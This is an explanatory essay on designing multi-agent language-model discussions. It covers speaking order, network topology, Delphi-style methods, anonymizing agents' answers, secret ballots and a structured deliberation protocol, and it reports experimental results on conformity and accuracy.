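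Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so this experiment can't show whether taking turns makes a group less accurate. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) used exam questions. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the group's answer was the majority of their final answers. Across ten pairings of models, the weaker models averaged 41.3% accuracy on their own and the stronger ones 62.3%.

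The group was right 68.8% of the time when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Speaking order had a much larger effect on whose answer the group chose. When the two sides had given different answers on their own and the group settled on one of them, it chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8% of the time if that agent spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Even with the stronger agent last, the group was right more often than the stronger agent working alone, though the group used twelve messages instead of one.

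Some human groups use the opposite order to protect their junior members. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, has the junior judges speak first in capital cases. Later commentators explain that this keeps them from deferring to their seniors. The custom works only if the senior judges are hard to sway, and the stronger agent in the experiment apparently wasn't. When Xu and colleagues told it to be less agreeable, it regained much of the influence it had lost by speaking last, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Giving the same instruction to the weaker agents instead lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. When the stronger agent was told to be less agreeable and the weaker agents were told to be more agreeable, the stronger agent prevailed more often, but the group was right slightly less often than when only the stronger agent was instructed.

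Order may matter less in a longer exchange. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents leaned further right at first if the Republican opened and further left if the Democrat did. Most of this difference had disappeared by the closing remarks. It may not fade in the same way when agents solve exam questions, because they have no assigned position to return to, unlike agents playing partisans.

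Having agents answer simultaneously avoids the question of who goes first, but Xu and colleagues did not test this, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Some ordering remains, because the program still has to paste the answers into each agent's prompt one after another. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers placed later had more influence on the outcome. An operator can at least shuffle the answers differently for each agent.

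### Who hears whom

In the simplest topology, every agent hears every other. In a ring, each hears only its neighbours, and in a chain, each hears only the one before it. In a star, one agent, the hub, hears all the others, and they hear only the hub. Limiting the links is meant to stop one agent's mistake from reaching the whole group before anyone has examined it.

The oldest theories of how opinions spread treat an opinion as a number and listening as averaging. Suppose three agents estimate the probability that a claim is true at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. In each round, every agent moves its estimate halfway towards the mean of the estimates it hears.

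| Agent | At the start | One round later, if all hear all | One round later, if the first agent is the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If every agent hears every other, the opinions converge on their mean of 0.5, so each agent has a third of the influence on the result. In the star, the hub starts at 0.9, hears two opinions of 0.3 and drops to 0.6. The other two hear only the hub and rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so the hub has half of the influence. Two of the three agents first thought the claim was probably false, and now all three think it is probably true, although nobody has offered a new fact. With ten outer agents at 0.3 instead of two, the hub would still bring everyone to 0.6, while a group in which every agent hears every other would settle at about 0.35.

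In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) derive general formulas for such networks using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an averaging model from sociology in which agents are pulled back towards their initial opinions. If one agent never changes its opinion and the others are not pulled back towards theirs, all of them eventually adopt the stubborn agent's opinion, even when every agent hears every other. If the others are partly pulled back, a stubborn agent has the most influence at the hub of a star network, less in a network where every agent hears every other, and the least as an outer agent in a star. Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches the behaviour of real groups of language models.

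*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared centralized and distributed networks. Seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. In the centralized network, a star, six agents reported to a hub agent, which decided after a single round. In the distributed networks, agents exchanged answers with two to six neighbours until they all agreed or ten rounds had passed.

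In most runs, a formula calculated each agent's new answer by weighing its own view against its neighbours' according to the confidence each had stated. Some of the conformity was therefore built into the software. The researchers also ran the networks without the formula, so that agents simply read the messages and answered. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the self-reliance setting that usually worked best:

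| Network | Accuracy with the formula | Rounds | Accuracy without it | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 82% | 1 | 71% | 1 |
| Ring, two neighbours each | 79% | 5.1 | 71% | 6.9 |
| All hear all | 85% | 3.4 | 76% | 5.0 |

More links made agreement faster and, on average, more accurate, with or without the formula. But Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below 0.09, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

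The star was fast, but its accuracy depended on the model at its hub. A GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time even when half of the other agents ran on the older GPT-3.5, while a GPT-3.5 hub was right only 77% of the time when half of the others ran on GPT-4o. Each hub also agreed more with agents running the same model. Han and colleagues attribute this to a preference for familiar reasoning, but copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which would produce the same pattern without any such preference.

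They also warn of cascades in which a well-connected group becomes confident of a wrong answer. GPT-4o groups made more high-confidence errors when agents had many neighbours and gave little weight to their own views. The warning is plausible, but the evidence is a colour-coded chart without a statistical test, and the same well-connected groups were the most accurate overall.

Under averaging theories, no opinion ever leaves the range of the group's starting opinions. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this with three copies of a model that diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent heard one other agent over five rounds. An agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value in 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, 27% with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3-32B. In one Llama run, it rose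 from 0.60 to 0.93.

Leaving the range can be rational. If two agents start from even odds and independent evidence takes each of them to 60%, together they should be about 69% sure. But these agents had all read the same symptoms, so a colleague's opinion gave them no new evidence about the patient. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent's first answer doesn't fully reveal a hidden belief, which keeps pulling at its stated opinion. Adding this pull to the averaging model greatly improved predictions of new runs for Llama, made little difference for Qwen and made predictions worse for gpt-oss. They acknowledge that the positive result rests on one model. Llama's groups also reached the right diagnosis least often, ending with it in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others. Averaging is therefore useful for predicting which agent a network favours, but it predicts the group's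 final confidence poorly.

A chain has a different weakness, because each agent works from the previous one's output and adds its own small errors. If four agents perform each step and the program averages their results, independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error is divided by the square root of four, so it halves. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar difference, with errors building up roughly twice as much in a chain as in a star or mesh with four peers.

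A moderate number of links may not always be best. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while preserving useful information. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a less favourable trade-off, in which sparse links weaken the influence of both harmful and useful information and dense links strengthen both. If so, cutting links helps a group whose members are mostly right at the start but hurts one that needs to spread a rare correct answer. Topology may also matter little on ordinary questions. Kaesberg cites two earlier studies in which the pattern of discussion hardly affected accuracy.

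### Delphi, nominal groups and the wisdom of crowds

Human organisations have combined these rules since the 1950s, when researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method to collect forecasts from experts without bringing them together. Each expert first answers a questionnaire alone. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary, typically the median and spread of the estimates, often with the anonymous reasons experts gave for unusual ones. The experts revise their answers, and after a few rounds the facilitator takes the median or mean as the result. The experts answer independently and simultaneously, and they hear one another only through the facilitator, who is supposed to have no opinion.

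The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, brings people into one room but restricts when they talk:

1. Everyone writes down ideas in silence.
2. Each person in turn reads out one idea, and a facilitator lists it for all to see, without discussion, until nobody has more to add.
3. The group discusses each idea, mainly to clarify it.
4. Everyone ranks or rates the ideas privately, and the facilitator adds up the results.

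Speaking in turn is less risky here than in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, because everyone writes down their ideas before anyone speaks.

The evidence for both methods is fairly good. In a 1999 review of experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Gene Rowe and George Wright reported that Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of individual judgments in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, but laboratory versions of Delphi often used students instead of experts and gave thin feedback instead of reasons. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups that estimated, talked and then estimated again were more accurate than both ordinary discussion groups and Delphi groups.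 So talking after an independent first answer can be useful, at least for people.

A well-known experiment by Jan Lorenz and co-authors (2011), *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, seems to show the opposite. The researchers asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and paid them for accuracy. Participants estimated each answer five times. Between estimates, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw their group's average, and some saw every member's estimate. When participants saw others' estimates, the range of their answers narrowed, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of that range, and participants grew more confident. Anyone who took the group's agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted its estimates too much.

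These participants exchanged numbers without reasons, which is much less than a good Delphi facilitator passes on. The pattern of contacts also affects the result. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a similar task in larger groups. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the average estimate became more accurate, because people further from the truth revised more. When one person was a hub, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

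Feedback improves a group's judgment if the members who know less are the ones who yield. This would explain why, in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, a less agreeable strong agent helped its group, while less agreeable weak agents harmed theirs. Language models won't necessarily yield this way, since GPT-4.1's willingness to yield depended on whether it had already spoken. An operator can check whether they do by using questions with known answers to measure the net correction rate from Mansuri and colleagues' theory.

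## Hiding who said what inside a discussion

A Delphi facilitator usually passes on the experts' reasons without their names, so that nobody gives a weak argument extra credit because a famous person made it. Response anonymization applies this idea to agents by removing every label that shows which agent wrote which answer, including the labels on the reading agent's own answers. Choi, Zhu and Li, who earlier wrote *Debate or Vote*, proposed and tested this rule in *When Identity Skews Debate* (2026).

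### What changes in the prompt

In an ordinary debate, the program shows each agent its previous answer under the words "This was your most recent opinion", followed by the other agents' opinions. In the anonymized version, it shows the same answers in random order, labeled "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2". The agent still sees the question and every explanation in full.

In one of the paper's examples, a baby who drinks cow-milk formula has persistent diarrhoea after an intestinal infection. A small Llama agent correctly answered that the baby temporarily lacks the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also blamed milk sugar, but its final answer was "fructose intolerance", a different condition. With labels, the agent reasoned its way to the right diagnosis again, noted that the other agent had a different view, and then gave the peer's answer. Without labels, it weighed the same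 two explanations and kept the right one.

The agents in most of these experiments are copies of one model, so there are no well-known names to hide. The label that matters is the one marking which statements are an agent's own.

### Separating deference from belief

Choi and colleagues look only at cases in which an agent and its peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent now gives the peer's earlier answer. Obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two needn't add up to one, because the agent can also switch to a third answer. (This measure of conformity counts every move to the peer's answer, including moves made for good reasons.)

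High conformity alone doesn't prove bias, since an agent that was unsure of its answer may be right to give it up. To separate bias from reasonable doubt, the researchers model an agent's beliefs as an amount of "mass" on each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total mass. When it reads the previous round, it adds w_self to the mass on its own answer and w_peer to the mass on its peer's answer.

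Suppose an agent has a mass of 3 on its own answer, 2 on its peer's and 1 on everything else.

| | Own answer | Peer's answer | Other answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After adding 1 for itself and 3 for the peer | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| After adding 2 for each | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

With unequal weights, conformity is 0.5 and obstinacy is 0.4, so the agent is more likely to adopt its peer's answer than to keep its own, even though it initially believed more strongly in its own. With equal weights, conformity is 0.4 and obstinacy is 0.5.

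The paper's main theorem gives the gap between the two measures:

conformity − obstinacy = [(peer's mass − own mass) + (w_peer − w_self)] / total mass after reading.

The masses are those before reading. The first difference is the belief difference and the second is the identity bias. In the example with unequal weights, the belief difference is −1 and the identity bias is +2, so the gap is 0.1. An agent that can't tell which answer is its own has no reason to weight the two differently, so anonymization should remove the identity bias without changing the belief difference. The gap in the example then becomes −0.1.

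Choi and colleagues define the identity bias coefficient as the gap with labels minus the gap without them, which is 0.2 here. A positive value means that labels make the agent defer to its peer, and a negative value that they make it stick to its own answer. The coefficient equals the theorem's identity-bias term only if anonymization leaves the total weight unchanged. If the anonymous agent added 1 for each answer instead of 2, the coefficient would be 0.225.

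For copies of one model, the theory predicts that the average gap without labels is zero, which is easy to check. An agent that says A is as likely to face a peer that says B as the other way round, so the belief differences cancel out. The prediction doesn't depend on the belief model, because if two copies write the answers and the program shuffles them, nothing in the prompt reveals which answer the reader wrote.

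### What happened without labels

The researchers tested five models in groups of five copies, with each copy seeing one peer. The benchmarks were graduate-level science questions, school mathematics, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, and 272 medical questions from the exam collection MMLU. These are the first-round results on the medical questions:

| Model | Conformity with labels | Obstinacy with labels | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
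|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.709 | 0.274 | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama-8B | 0.543 | 0.392 | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.404 | 0.486 | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With labels, Qwen-32B took its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements, although the peer was a copy of itself with the same information. Without labels, it chose the two answers about equally often. Across all models and benchmarks, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive. Both exceptions came from Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answer especially in mathematics, keeping it in 54% of labelled disagreements and taking its peer's in 23%.

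The Llama-8B result is harder to explain. Its gap went from 0.151 to −0.157, so without labels the agents kept their own answers more often than they took their peer's. If the copies were identical and the order random, this should happen only by chance, and the results table has no error bars to show how likely that is. The coefficient of 0.307 makes the result look better than it is, because it is about twice the gap there was to remove. An operator who tries the rule should therefore check that the gap without labels is close to zero, not just that the coefficient is large.

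### Less bias, but about the same accuracy

Choi and colleagues also measured how often agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, anonymization cut the harmful switches by 64.3% and the helpful ones by only 14.9%. This was a better result than that of Hao and colleagues, who suppressed more helpful switches than harmful ones by promoting independence.

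But the final accuracy of the three models compared, Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, stayed largely the same on the four benchmarks. This is possible because the switching rates cover only disagreements, and a majority vote often gives the same result when one or two agents change their answers.

The paper includes a proof that no systematic gain should be expected. Suppose every agent gives the right answer with probability 0.6. Reading another agent's answer then leaves an agent's belief in the right answer at 0.6 on average, whatever weight it gives that answer. Changing the weights changes who follows whom, but not how often agents are right on average. The proof assumes that all agents have the same beliefs and that an answer's weight never depends on the quality of its argument. A group whose members can recognise a better argument might still gain.

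So operators have little reason to expect this rule to make the final answer more accurate. The case for it is stronger if they treat agreement between agents as a sign of confidence, since agreement means less when agents give up their own answers simply because a different answer is labelled "other".

### More peers, more rounds and different roles

With several peers, the agent can still count how many gave each answer. Suppose four peers all give the same answer in the example, and every answer has a weight of 2. The agent's own answer now has a mass of 5 and the peers' answer has 10, out of 16. Conformity is about 0.63 and obstinacy 0.31, even though the agent has no bias towards any label. Anonymization doesn't prevent this, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that a repeated claim is persuasive even when it has no speaker.

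The main text of *When Identity Skews Debate* says that identity bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in the experiment it refers to, the identity bias coefficient fell on every benchmark when Qwen-7B agents faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. The coefficient did rise from the first round to the second, so an operator who hides who said what should do so in every round.

In the paper's "heterogeneous" groups, all five agents run on the same model and differ only in the role their prompts assign: assistant, doctor, psychologist, mathematician or programmer. On the medical questions, these roles reduced the coefficient from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B and from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B. Anonymization still brought the gap below 0.1.

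### Tests with stronger models

No one seems to have repeated the original test on the leading models of 2026. The closest experiments hide something slightly different, such as the name of the model behind each answer.

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) adapted the coefficient to a system in which three agents score political statements from −2 to 2 on argument, respect and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent sees the others' scores, reasons and model names, and may revise its own scores. Dietrich measured how many points an agent moved towards the other two agents' average.

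| Group | Movement with names | Movement without names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| Three Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| Three GPT-5.2 agents | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Here "without names" means that the program also hid which model had checked the facts. When it hid only the names of the three scoring agents, the differences were between −0.018 and +0.003. Dietrich concludes that two opposing effects cancelled out, so hiding names in only one place can mislead an evaluator. But none of the differences was statistically significant, so a simpler reading is that model names had no detectable effect. The agents moved towards one another mostly for other reasons.

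Names had a clearer effect when agents had to choose between finished answers. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote answers to graduate-level science questions and then voted on them. When the ballot showed model names instead of labels such as "agent1", GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0%. Its answer won 40.9% of the time, up from 29.8%, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. The researchers did not measure accuracy in this comparison.

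So labels made most of the small models defer to a peer, but made GPT-5 favour itself. The two experiments used different models, labels and tasks, and it is unclear which difference matters. An operator shouldn't assume that the bias has the same direction everywhere.

Labels can also affect how bluntly agents criticise. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), one Claude 4 Sonnet agent proposed steps for cleaning a data table and another criticised them. When the critic saw role labels, it hedged, calling the plan "mostly sound". Without them, it rejected a step outright for using a column that didn't exist. Neither measure of accuracy changed significantly across the 50 tasks. Blunt criticism is useful only if the critic is right, and in this system a mistaken critic could make the other agent withdraw correct steps.

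### Recognising authors by their style

An agent that can't see names may still recognise a model by how it writes. This is a problem in mixed groups, where an agent could favour its own model or defer to one with a better reputation. Copies of one model with the same prompt all write alike, so their style doesn't reveal which copy wrote what.

Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, removed the names from analyses of political statements by Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mistral models and asked other models to identify the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70.4% of the time without examples and 99.6% with 40 labelled examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance without examples and reached only about 39% with them, so anonymity depends heavily on which model is reading. Some clues are obvious, such as GPT-5.2's repeated use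 of the phrase "not verifiable as stated".

Dietrich argues that only paraphrasing the text can fully remove such clues, but even that may not be enough. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell eight model families apart, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Text the classifier saw | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 81.4% |
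| Answer paraphrased in full by a language model | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, with the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 55.9% |

The classifier did slightly better when it could compare all eight families' answers to the same prompt. An agent in a debate can make a similar comparison because it sees several answers to one question. Word choice carries much of the signal, and word order seems to matter little. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced a classifier's accuracy.

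The aim of all these experiments was to identify the author. They don't show that agents do so in a debate when nobody asks, or that they treat an answer differently after recognising its author. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 81% of the time even under neutral labels, but it may have found its own reasoning convincing. Paraphrasing every message would add cost and could drop a fact or weaken an argument, so it is worth doing only if an operator has evidence that agents favour answers because of who wrote them.

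### When the reader can't tell an expert from a novice

If one agent has a medical database and the other four are guessing, hiding names removes information that the group could have used. But an expert label can also make wrong claims more persuasive. In the experiment by Hu and Qu, right claims corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when they were unsourced and 78.4% when they were attributed to a panel of professors. The attribution made wrong claims more persuasive by almost as much. The label therefore helps only if the experts are more reliable.

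Choi and colleagues tested whether anonymization stops agents from listening to an expert. On the medical questions, it reduced conformity to the "doctor" from 52.2% to 34.8% and to the plain "assistant" from 64.3% to 42.9%, a one-third drop in both cases. This is weak evidence that anonymization is harmless, because both roles scored about 80% when they worked alone, so the "doctor" had no real advantage in expertise. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 23 cases for the doctor and 14 for the assistant.

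Current agents may not make good use of expertise even when they know who has it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member even after learning who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. Compromising also made them harder for a malicious member to mislead.

If this is typical, hiding an expert's name does little harm today, but it will do more as agents get better at deferring to the right colleague. An operator can avoid some of this harm by hiding names from the agents but keeping them for its own use, for example to give the expert's vote more weight. Hiding names does more harm when agents meet repeatedly, because they can't learn which peers are reliable without knowing who said what.

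### Double-blind peer review

Scientific journals have faced the same choice for decades. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers.

In *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (2017), Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin compared the two systems at a computer science conference. Single-blind and double-blind reviewers assessed the same papers, and those who saw the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies.

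From 2019, Charles Fox and colleagues randomly assigned papers submitted to the journal *Functional Ecology* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names visible. This is by far the largest such trial at a journal, according to PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. They report in *Double blind peer review affects reviewer ratings* that papers did worse on average when reviewers couldn't see the names. The British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial* adds that named review favoured authors from richer countries and from countries with better English, and that hiding names reduced this advantage but made no difference to gender gaps.

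Blinding's effect on the quality of the reviews themselves is less clear. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled three trials that measured review quality (1,024 manuscripts) and three that measured rejection rates (564 manuscripts). It found no clear effect on either, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. As with agents, hiding names can reduce a bias without measurably improving quality. Quality is harder to measure for journals, because a paper has no answer key.

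Reviewers can also try to guess who the authors are. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) examined three computer science conferences:

| Conference | Reviews without a correct guess | Papers that no reviewer guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 90% | 75% |
| OOPSLA | 74% | 50% |
| PLDI | 81% | 44% |

Most reviewers didn't identify an author, but with several reviewers per paper, at least one often did. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often but were no more accurate. Language models may weaken this anonymity, because they can infer likely authors from an anonymized manuscript. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) therefore calls double-blind review a "probabilistic safeguard", and finds that it protects authors better in some fields than in others.

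Agents can guess who wrote a message more easily than reviewers can guess who wrote a paper, because a debate involves only a few models while a conference has thousands of possible authors. But an operator can automatically paraphrase every message to disguise its author, which few scientists would accept for their papers.

### The secret ballot

A secret ballot hides less than double-blind review does, because people can argue under their own names and only the vote is private. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia adopted the modern version in 1856, with official ballot papers that voters marked in private. A landlord or employer who can't check how someone voted can't easily buy the vote or punish the voter. Legislatures, by contrast, usually vote in public so that citizens can hold their representatives to account.

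For agents, the equivalent is a discussion with names followed by a private vote. Readers can still take expertise into account, and agents have less reason to hide disagreement when they vote. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tested whether privacy affects votes, using a question with no right answer. The prompt told each model that it was one of 20 people choosing a fruit to display in a room, that it preferred an apple, and that everyone it had asked preferred a banana. The prompt then said either that everyone would see the model's vote or that the vote was anonymous.

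Making votes public was enough to increase conformity in four of the six models, but not in GPT-5.1. That model conformed much more when told that its public vote would affect its later evaluation, and also conformed more when it would keep working with the same people. One small Llama model didn't conform under any condition. A secret ballot is therefore most useful where agents have something at stake in how others see them, and a test without such stakes may underestimate its value.

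A ballot should also hide the running count. When Tian and colleagues let agents see the votes already cast, the answer that got the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when the count was hidden. Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their choice. Many countries similarly restrict publishing exit polls until voting ends.

A private vote after a discussion may still be too late if repeating the majority's answer in public has already led agents to believe it. An operator can detect this by also holding a private vote before the discussion. If many agents switched to the majority's answer although nobody offered a new fact or argument, the first vote may be the better one to use.

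## Formal procedure: types of contribution, phases and recorded objections

An operator can control who speaks when, who hears whom and whether names appear, and still let agents write anything on their turn. In an ordinary debate, one message can mix a proposal, an objection and a compliment, and the program that passes it on does not distinguish between them. Committees and parliaments require members to make clear whether they are moving a motion, amending one or raising a point of order, and the chair handles each differently.

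*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) specifies an unusually complete formal procedure for agents, called Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI). It combines assigned roles, labelled contributions, fixed phases and a final record of who disagreed.

### Roles, phases and 14 types of contribution

DCI uses four agents with different prompts. The Framer works out what the question really is, the Explorer suggests unusual options, the Challenger looks for hidden assumptions and risks, and the Integrator combines the group's ideas. These roles are only tendencies, so the Challenger may also make proposals.

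A session has five phases. The group first agrees on the question and its limits. Each agent then gives its own view before seeing the others'. In the third phase, the agents respond to one another. In the fourth, they narrow the discussion to between two and four possible paths and list their remaining disagreements. The last phase produces the decision.

Every contribution carries one of 14 labels, which Prakash groups by purpose:

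| Purpose | Types of contribution | Expected failure without them |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Frame, clarify, reframe | The group solves the wrong problem |
| Finding options | Propose, extend, spawn (open a session on a sub-problem) | The group settles on the first idea |
| Testing | Ask, challenge | Nobody examines the proposals |
| Combining | Bridge, synthesize, recall (bring back a sub-session's result) | The group has a list of views but no joint judgment |
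| Evidence and revision | Ground, update | Agents sound more certain than they should |
| Closing | Recommend | The discussion never ends |

The agent also states its purpose, such as testing an assumption, and names what it is responding to. If a message doesn't fit the format, the software rejects it and prompts the agent again. But this check doesn't establish whether a message labelled "challenge" contains a real objection. Prakash expects an agent that receives a challenge to defend its idea, refine it, update its view or concede. Of these responses, only "update" is among the 14 types, so an agent has no labelled way to concede, and the format doesn't require it to reply.

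The agents' shared workspace is a document with sections for the problem, ways of looking at it, ideas, tensions, the emerging synthesis and next actions. The "tensions" section records which positions conflict, the evidence for each and what would settle the disagreement, so it stays visible even if the latest messages are all friendly.

### One decision, stage by stage

Prakash published a condensed log of a session in which agents had to plan a software system that processes 100,000 events a second, delivers each event exactly once and keeps a complete audit trail. Four engineers would have three months to build it.

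Before the discussion, the program sets the criteria for judging options and the limits, which by default are two rounds, five options and three finalists. It then goes through eight stages:

1. Each agent privately submits a first view. The Framer asked whether "exactly once" covered only delivery or also everything that happens afterwards. The Explorer proposed a permanent ledger with cryptographic links between batches of events. The Challenger doubted that four engineers could meet the requirements in time, and the Integrator asked whether a weaker guarantee would do.
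2. The program merges duplicate ideas and groups the rest into at most five options.
3. The agents add support, objections and evidence to each option. The Framer argued that exactly-once delivery is unachievable in a distributed system, but that the system could process each event only once by ignoring repeats. The Challenger objected that the ledger was too large a project for this team.
4. The agents revise, merge or drop options until at most three remain.
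5. Each agent scores the finalists on every criterion. The program multiplies each score by the agent's confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the subject, and adds up the results, giving some criteria more weight than others.
6. The program stops if one option leads by a set margin, if an option has enough support, or if no remaining objection is fatal. Otherwise it goes back to stage 3. In this session, the plan to ignore repeats won by the required margin after the first round.
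7. If the rounds run out without a winner, a fixed series of rules chooses one. As a last resort, the Integrator picks between the top two.
8. The program writes a "decision packet" containing the chosen option and the reasons for it, unresolved objections, a minority report, next steps and conditions for reopening the decision.

New options can enter during stage 3 only if they differ materially from the existing ones, could plausibly be better, come with evidence and arrive before a cutoff. If there are two rounds, the cutoff is the end of the first. This keeps the discussion from expanding indefinitely, but it also excludes good ideas that agents have in the last round.

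The scoring rule rewards overconfidence unless the agents' confidence tracks their accuracy. If two agents have equally strong evidence and equal relevance, one that states a confidence of 0.9 has 1.8 times the influence of one that states 0.5.

Prakash uses the limits on rounds, options and sub-sessions to prove that every session ends. The proof does not guarantee that the decision is right or that the agents agree with it. In the experiment described below, 51% of sessions needed the fixed rules in stage 7.

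### The minority report

According to the minority report from the software session, the ledger was still the better design for auditing, though impractical for this team. The group would reopen the decision if the client insisted on true exactly-once delivery, if traffic grew tenfold, or if the team or schedule shrank further. An operator could have software monitor the traffic and start a new session automatically.

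Prakash compares the minority report to a dissenting opinion in court. In 1896, John Marshall Harlan was the only US Supreme Court justice to dissent when the court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*. His dissent changed nothing at the time, but his reasoning was on record when the court ruled against segregated schools in 1954.

Minority positions among agents are worth recording if they are sometimes right and a later reader can tell when. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. Its system, AgentAuditor, compares the agents' reasoning at the points where it diverges. When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, AgentAuditor recovered the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics problems and 82% on competition problems, while largely preserving the majority's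 right answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) applies a small classifier to debate logs to decide when to overturn a majority vote. Both methods need a record of more than the winning answer.

### The test on 45 tasks

Prakash compared DCI with simpler systems on 45 tasks. All the systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning mode off because it had caused formatting failures. The single agent received the full problem. In the unstructured debate, four agents exchanged messages without roles, phases or labels. In the vote, four agents answered separately and a language model chose the best answer. Scores run from 1 to 10. Tokens are the word fragments that models process.

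| Tasks | DCI | Unstructured debate | Single agent | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile (5) | 9.56 | 9.03 | 9.25 | 9.30 |
| Late evidence (5) | 9.24 | 8.45 | 9.60 | 9.26 |
| Risk analysis (5) | 8.48 | 7.83 | 8.85 | 8.03 |
| Disagreement (5) | 8.15 | 8.24 | 8.87 | 8.68 |
| Policy (10) | 8.55 | 8.03 | 8.82 | 8.26 |
| Software architecture (10) | 8.13 | 5.78 | 8.73 | 9.19 |
| Routine (5) | 5.39 | 8.58 | 7.88 | 8.86 |
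| All 45 | 8.24 | 7.75 | 8.84 | 8.78 |
| Average tokens per task | 237,565 | 9,458 | 3,809 | 31,987 |

On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than unstructured debate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.54. The ten architecture tasks, on which debate did unusually badly, account for about 62% of this gain. Without them, the average gain is about half as large. On the tasks chosen for genuine disagreement, where a procedure that preserves dissent should be most useful, DCI scored slightly lower than debate.

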